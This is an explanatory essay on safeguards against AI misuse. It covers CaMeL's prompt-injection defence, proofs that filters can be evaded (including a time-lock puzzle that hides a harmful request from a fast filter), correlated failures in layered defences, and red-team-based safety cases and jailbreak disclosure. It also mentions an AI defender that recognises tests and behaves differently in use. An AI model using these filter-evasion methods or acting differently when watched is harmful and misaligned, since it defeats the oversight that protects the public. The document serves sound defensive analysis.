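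CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies similar thinking to the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains the design. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents and extracts facts from them, but it can't change the plan or use tools. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan.

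This fixes the assistant's steps, but not the data it uses. If a user asks it to send a report to a colleague and the address comes from a doctored document, the assistant follows the correct steps but sends the report to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels before each tool call.

The hidden text cannot add a step to the plan, however persuasive it is, provided that the interpreter has no exploitable bugs and the user's own request is trustworthy. Protecting the data also depends on rules that forbid the right things. A false statement in a document can still end up in a summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which still has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance and so prevent strong guarantees about where information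 goes. It recommends a simpler language built for security.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes tests in which CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences, because writing a program takes more text than choosing a tool. Nasr and colleagues left designs like CaMeL out of their study, so it has no comparable figure for an adaptive attacker. The case for CaMeL depends more on its design than on its test scores.

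### Why no detector can be perfect

Other proofs show what a defence cannot do. Fred Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) showed that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the verdict is "not a virus". If the detector calls this program a virus, it never spreads, so it isn't one. If the detector calls it harmless, it spreads, so it is one. The verdict is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

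The argument assumes nothing about how fast computers are, but it does require a detector that reaches a verdict on every possible program, with no misses and no false alarms. If false alarms are allowed, the contradiction disappears, because the detector can flag any program it cannot settle. Memory-safe compilers work this way and reject some harmless programs. Fred Cohen himself suggested tolerating both kinds of error to catch a large number of viruses. He pointed out that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, although some virus can also get past any particular detector. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) likewise notes that the impossibility result does not make detection hopeless.

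In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) make two arguments about screens that judge the meaning of a model's output. One uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A screen that has to recognise every piece of harmful code faces this problem. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory.

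Their other argument applies to outputs of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that a user specifies. A dangerous answer is still dangerous in code if the user can decode it, so a consistent screen has to block the coded version too. But any harmless text could be a forbidden text in some code. If the screen has no information about which code the user knows, it must either block everything or allow everything.

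The proof is sound, but it allows for codes that a real attacker is unlikely to have. A code that turned a weapon recipe into a particular cake recipe would have to contain most of the weapon recipe, so a user who had the code would hardly need the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would usually need a general-purpose code, such as encryption. Encrypted text normally looks like gibberish, and an operator could refuse to pass it on.

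### Filters weaker than the model they guard

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that a hidden message need not look like gibberish. They consider a filter that checks prompts and runs much faster than the model behind it, as most filters do. Their proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. An attacker locks a harmful request inside the puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

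The classic puzzle starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two secret primes:

answer = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

In a small example, *n* = 5 × 7 = 35, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Someone who knows only *n* starts with 2, squares it ten times modulo 35 and gets 16. The puzzle's maker also knows the primes and can therefore work out that the powers of 2 repeat every 4 × 6 = 24 steps. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 24 leaves a remainder of 16, so the maker needs only 2¹⁶, which takes four squarings. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

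Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, some model and some source of harmful prompts would defeat every fast filter. The model in the proof is built to look for puzzles and obey the instructions it finds inside. They admit that this is contrived, but say that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The warning is fair, but it is not evidence that any commercial model behaves this way.

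The theorem also applies only to filters without access to the model's internals. It does not cover the probes in Anthropic's 2026 screen, which read the model's internal signals, but those probes might still miss such a prompt.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, provided that the harm in an answer is hidden from both and appears only when someone acts on it. They also prove two results in which the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key for encrypting messages to it. Either form of cooperation defeats any filter that runs in a practical amount of time (technically, polynomial time).

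### Whether the assumptions still hold

Unlike the earlier impossibility results, those of Ball and colleagues depend on certain problems being hard to solve. In the autumn of 2026, AI overturned several beliefs of that kind.

| Result | Assumption about difficulty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No perfect virus detector | None | Stands |
| No perfect screen for meaning | None | Stands |
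| Fast prompt filters and answer filters can fail | Time-lock puzzles exist | The version based on RSA is in doubt, but versions based on lattices remain |
| Prompt filters can fail if model and attacker share a secret key | One-way functions exist | No known threat |
| Prompt filters can fail if the model publishes a key | Public-key encryption exists | RSA is in doubt, but lattice systems remain |

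Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the *exponential time hypothesis*, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation appeared a month later. None of the theorems above assumes the hypothesis. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, can exist even if the hypothesis is false. They could not exist if P equalled NP, but whether it does is still an open question.

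The news about encryption matters more. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency did not say which either in its warning three days earlier. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

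RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes that multiply to give a number like *n*. If that has become easy, a filter could find them, take the shortcut and open the puzzle. Ball and colleagues built their proof on RSA numbers, but they also cite time-lock puzzles based on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Lattice cryptography has fared better this autumn. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers. It also found no better quantum attack on lattices without special structure, and some of its results strengthened the case for them. It found a new quantum attack on structured lattices, but against today's standards this takes vastly more computing than older attacks that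 are already impractical. Separate attacks based on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis slightly improve on earlier attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. The theorems about fast filters therefore probably still hold, though on a different foundation from the original proof's.

Nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard. People rely on them because skilled attackers have tried for years to solve them and failed. Goldwasser, one of Ball's co-authors, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that such stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. But a proof based on cryptography is still only as secure as the assumption behind it, which people can test but have not proved, and which a cleverer attacker may still overturn.

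### Guarantees for narrower tasks

The impossibility results concern defences that must judge the meaning or behaviour of almost any input while letting harmless material through. They do not set a minimum miss rate against real attackers. For example, a virus detector could misjudge Fred Cohen's self-contradicting program but correctly classify every program that anyone has released. The results also do not prevent a company from showing that its screen misses fewer than one in 1,000 attacks from a stated source.

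A narrower task can allow certainty. An assistant that may give only answers from an approved list cannot reveal a weapon recipe that is not on the list, although Glukhov and colleagues note that this restriction makes a model much less useful. A DNA company can be certain whether an order contains any sequence on a list, because the check depends only on the letters. But whether the DNA could do harm depends on biology, and the proteins that AI tools redesigned showed that checking against a list can be a poor guide to harm.

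Engineers could prove that wastewater surveillance software never discards a fragment that matches a listed pathogen, but not that the pathogen's genetic material had reached the sewer.

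## Layered defences and the decision to rely on them

Tests and proofs are unlikely to show that a single barrier stops every attack, so engineers put several in a row and hope that each will catch what the others miss. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combines classifiers with access controls, safety training for the model and later monitoring of how people have used it. How much protection the layers add depends mainly on whether they fail on the same attacks.

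### What a second layer adds

Suppose two content screens each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss 1% × 1% of attacks, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that 2% of attacks are hard, and that each screen misses half of these and stops everything else. Each screen still misses 1% of attacks, so testing them separately would give the same figures as before. But the two together miss a quarter of the hard attacks, which is 0.5% of all attacks, fifty times as many as if the screens failed independently. An attacker who has learned which attacks are hard can send only those and get through 25% of the time. Even with five such screens, about 3% of the hard attacks would succeed.

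Eckhardt and Lee described this effect in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to do the same job. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input *x*. If the teams work separately, the chance that two programs both fail on that input is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure rate = average of θ(*x*)² = (average of θ(*x*))² + variance of θ(*x*)

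If failures were independent, the programs would all fail together at a rate equal to the squared average. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if all are equally hard. In the example, the two terms are 0.01% and 0.49%. Programs can therefore fail together far more often than independence would imply, even if no team has copied from another.

In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Six programs never failed in a million tests, and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times more than expected if their failures had been independent. Some students had made the same mistake, and others had made different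 mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

Layers of different kinds can do better. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods, which replaced the variance with a covariance that can be zero or even negative. If every attack that is hard for one screen to catch is easy for the other, no attack gets past both.

A mediocre layer that fails for unrelated reasons can therefore add more protection than a second copy of a good one. Suppose the second layer misses 10% of hard attacks and 10% of all others. Together the two layers miss 0.1% of attacks, compared with 0.5% for the two similar screens, and an attacker who sends only hard attacks succeeds 5% of the time instead of 25%.

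### Layers built on the same model

AI makes it easy to add layers that resemble one another. A company may build its assistant, input screen and output screen from one base model, then train both screens on the same collection of jailbreaks. These layers lack even the separation between teams that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. If both screens miss exactly the same attacks, the joint miss rate stays at 1%.

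*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) reports a small test of three AI tools on 13 pairs of viral and human proteins known to bind to each other. The tools failed to predict binding in six, five and four of the pairs, and all three missed the same three pairs. If the misses had fallen at random, the tools would on average have had fewer than one missed pair in common, and an overlap of three or more would occur only about 1% of the time.

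The tools were closely related. One was a modified version of AlphaFold 3, and another worked from protein structures AlphaFold 3 had predicted. This relationship may explain the overlap, though those three pairs may simply be hard for any current method. DNA companies also don't rely on these tools for screening, so the result is more a warning about combining similar models than a measurement of any real defence.

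Using different base models probably helps, since the successful attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed rarely worked on a different model. However, other attacks on AI agents have worked across models more often. A layer that does not judge text, such as an identity check, probably has less in common with a classifier than a second classifier would.

Testers can look for dependence between the layers by running both on every attack and recording which ones each layer misses. Out of 2,000 random attacks, a first layer with a 1% miss rate will miss about 20. If the layers are independent, the second will probably stop all 20. If both layers find the same attacks hard, as in the example above, the second will miss about ten of them. Confirming a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000 directly would take a much larger test, with about 30,000 attacks and no failures.

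For such a test, the first layer must let everything through, because any attack it blocks never reaches the second. Even if the result is good, an adaptive attacker can search for the attacks that both layers miss, however few there are.

### When the attacker must succeed many times

Repeated attempts favour an attacker who needs one success, but the arithmetic can reverse when an attack has many steps and the defender needs to notice only one of them. If a monitor catches each step with probability *c*, and the steps are independent,

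chance of finishing *k* steps unnoticed = (1 − *c*)ᵏ

A monitor with a 10% chance of detecting each step of an attacker's 30-step project would stop about 96% of such projects. This is the best reason to think some defences can work without being nearly perfect at any one point.

The benefit depends on what happens after detection. If the attacker can open a new account and start again, he has about an even chance of finishing at least once in sixteen tries. The hypothetical company in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore blocks requests and also suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious ones, then bans them if they continue. Identity checks make it harder for them to return, and staff report the worst cases to the authorities.

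The steps may also not be independent, because a universal jailbreak can get an attacker through all of them. Anthropic notes that a jailbreak that works on more tasks is more likely to cover every step of an attack. If the monitor fails to detect the technique at all, it is no more likely to catch an attack with 30 steps than an attack with one.

Defenders also cannot see some steps of an attack. An attacker who searches public code for flaws leaves no trace with its maintainers, though he may be detected later as he moves through a victim's network. If he asks an AI model for one dangerous answer and does the rest alone, the model's operator has only one chance to catch him.

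### Fast response in place of near-perfect prevention

A defender can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to limit the damage. In *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) argue for this approach to biological weapons. AI models can propose proteins unlike any in a screening database, and researchers often cannot tell whether a protein is dangerous without laboratory experiments. Feldman and Feldman say the United States should be able to design a countermeasure in days, manufacture it in weeks and distribute it before an outbreak becomes a crisis.

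This approach is easier to test than surveillance, because a government can rehearse its response and time each stage. Feldman and Feldman want regular exercises that run from the AI design of a pathogen to the distribution of a treatment. The same preparations would help against natural outbreaks, which are much more common than attacks.

However, they dismiss screening too quickly. Their test did not examine the software that DNA companies use, which caught nearly all of the most dangerous redesigned variants after it was updated. Those variants were based on known proteins, so the objection still applies to proteins that resemble nothing in a database. But screening that works against most attackers is still worth having alongside a fast response.

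Feldman and Feldman also explain why a fast response would be hard. A treatment has to bind to its target, be safe for patients and be possible to manufacture in quantity, and most AI-generated candidates fail at least one of these requirements. Companies hold much of the data needed to design better ones. When the article appeared in July 2025, the United States had no permanent federal capacity to mass-produce such treatments at short notice.

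Even a successful response allows some harm. An outbreak, for example, keeps growing until treatment arrives. Bombs and fast-acting poisons do their harm before anyone can respond, as does an AI assistant that sends private files to a stranger. Responding afterwards cannot undo that harm, though it can help prevent another attack.

Software is somewhere in between. If maintainers learn of a flaw because someone exploited it, a quick fix protects everyone the attacker has not yet reached, provided they install it. A hospital that takes more than a year to install updates benefits little from a patch that AI wrote within an hour.

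### From red-team hours to estimated risk

Prevention lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and response lowers the harm if it does. To decide whether a defence is good enough to use, someone has to combine estimates of both effects with an estimate of how many people will attempt an attack. A *safety case* makes this reasoning explicit in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

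The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes how an AI company can evaluate its safeguards. The company first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work and plans to reassess them regularly, since new jailbreaks may weaken them. Finally, it judges whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants outsiders to collect some of the evidence or at least review it.

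Clymer and colleagues, who include AISI staff, work through an example for an AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. Their main claim is that the assistant does not add more than a stated amount of expected harm. Narrower claims support it, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
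| The requests used in testing resemble those that novices would make | Expert judgement |
| The red team is more skilled than the novices | Experienced contractors, large rewards for success and no shares in the company |
| The model behaves in use as it does in tests | Arguments that hidden sabotage or pretence is unlikely |
| The estimate of risk is cautious | Expert judgement |
| The company will act within a month if risk approaches the limit | Written policies |
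| The safeguards will stay in place | Written commitments, and the view that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove them |

The claim about the model's behaviour is there because an AI defender may recognise a test and behave differently in use.

To measure the safeguards, red-teamers try to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests, and the company records how many answers each person has obtained after each hour of work. Constant bans would interrupt the work, so instead of banning red-teamers, the company tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their totals. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

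The next step is to work out how this extra time affects an attacker. Suppose a novice needs *r* answers and could use *Q* of them a day from an unprotected assistant. That takes *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those answers takes *E*(*r*) days, then

chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with safeguards = chance of success after *r*/*Q* days without them

Safeguards therefore delay novices without making any particular answer less useful. They reduce risk because many people give up before they finish. The expected harm per year is

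attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the safeguards double the time that everything takes:

| Days the novice is willing to spend | Share of novices | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 40% | 0.4% | 4% | 1% |
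| 120 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.31% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

With ten attempts a year, the unprotected assistant would add about 0.28 successes a year to those that would have happened anyway, and the protected one about 0.06. If the company had set its limit at 0.1, it could release the protected assistant but not the unprotected one.

A wrong guess about one input can also reverse the calculation's conclusion. If experts guess ten attempts a year and the true number is 20, the protected assistant adds about 0.12 successes and exceeds the limit, even though the red team's results have not changed. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. This is reasonable, because an explicit guess is easier to challenge than an unstated one, though the final figure should not be presented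 as more precise than the guesses behind it.

The limit applies to the risk an assistant adds compared with a world without it. If a rival's poorly protected model can already give a novice the same help, existing risk is higher and the new assistant adds less to it. A company could therefore meet its limit partly because other companies' safeguards are bad, while the total danger remains unacceptable.

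### Keeping the estimate up to date

A safety case written before release can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, using the same websites and black markets as attackers. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the company has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

They chose a one-month response deadline arbitrarily, then used a simulation to check whether it was short enough. In the simulation, novices began projects at random times, and at one point a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless. With the example settings, risk took three months to exceed the limit, because even a novice with unrestricted help needed time to finish, so a company that responded within a month would have acted in time.

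The example is least convincing for fast attacks. Clymer and colleagues assume that large-scale harm takes at least two weeks of work. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed such harm within days, but leave that problem for later research. Their case also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it provides little evidence about a government laboratory or a criminal group with its own experts.

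### Common standards

Companies that write their own safety cases also choose the test requests, the grader and the limit, so their cases are hard to compare. Several groups proposed common rules in 2026.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. It recommends that companies use shared benchmarks, with separate results for each type of biological risk, and report how often they refuse harmless requests, how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, and how capable the model is when they do. Jailbreaks sometimes make a model less accurate, so leaving out its capability after an attack could make a successful attack look more or less dangerous than it is.

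GovAI also wants a separate assessment for each major way a company offers a model. Programmers who connect to a model directly may face different safeguards from people who use the company's website, so a single figure for both could hide weaker safeguards in one of them. Companies would also have to explain how their requirements become stricter as models become more capable, and give vetted scientists a way to bypass restrictions that block their work.

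The report notes that most current tests cover the model's own safeguards but not access controls or monitoring after release. It outlines how evaluators might combine all three into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. Any such combination needs evidence about how the layers fail together, because adding up separate scores would overstate the protection that two similar classifiers provide.

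Other proposals grade the jailbreaks themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to the CVSS scores that security staff use to rank software flaws. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easily people can use it.

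Anthropic had earlier published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, with five levels from 0 to 4. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of task does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another known weakness, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other answers.

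Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner can find Log4Shell. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but it means that a company's record could improve simply because public tools had caught up.

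Severity ratings can help people decide how urgently to respond to a known attack, but they do not estimate how many others remain undiscovered. Governments still need an agreed scale. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the US government had Claude Fable 5 taken offline in 2026, days after its release, because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of cyber tasks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the government to collect reports of jailbreaks in one place, assess how severe they are and match its response to the severity.

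### Findings that the public cannot see

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that much of the evidence needed to judge a company's safeguards is secret. Among the leading developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI offer a definite way to report jailbreaks, and their reward programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require participants to sign nondisclosure agreements. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not discuss a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Both companies grade the reports themselves, using rules that participants cannot see.

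Three other companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

This secrecy weakens any argument based on published tests. A company can announce that hundreds of people failed to find a universal jailbreak and say nothing about a later group that succeeded. Anthropic has published some unfavourable results, including the 13 high-risk finds against its older screen, but outsiders cannot tell what any company has left out. The agreements may also stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness, which can then go unfixed for longer.

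Some secrecy is justified because publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they would let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected companies. Anthropic already has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no nondisclosure agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

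In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade jailbreaks by one set of rules, alert every affected company at once and publish how many it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long repairs took. Anyone checking a safety case would need these figures, though Gleave has an interest in how such a system works because his organisation tests models for AI companies. The clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it an attractive target.
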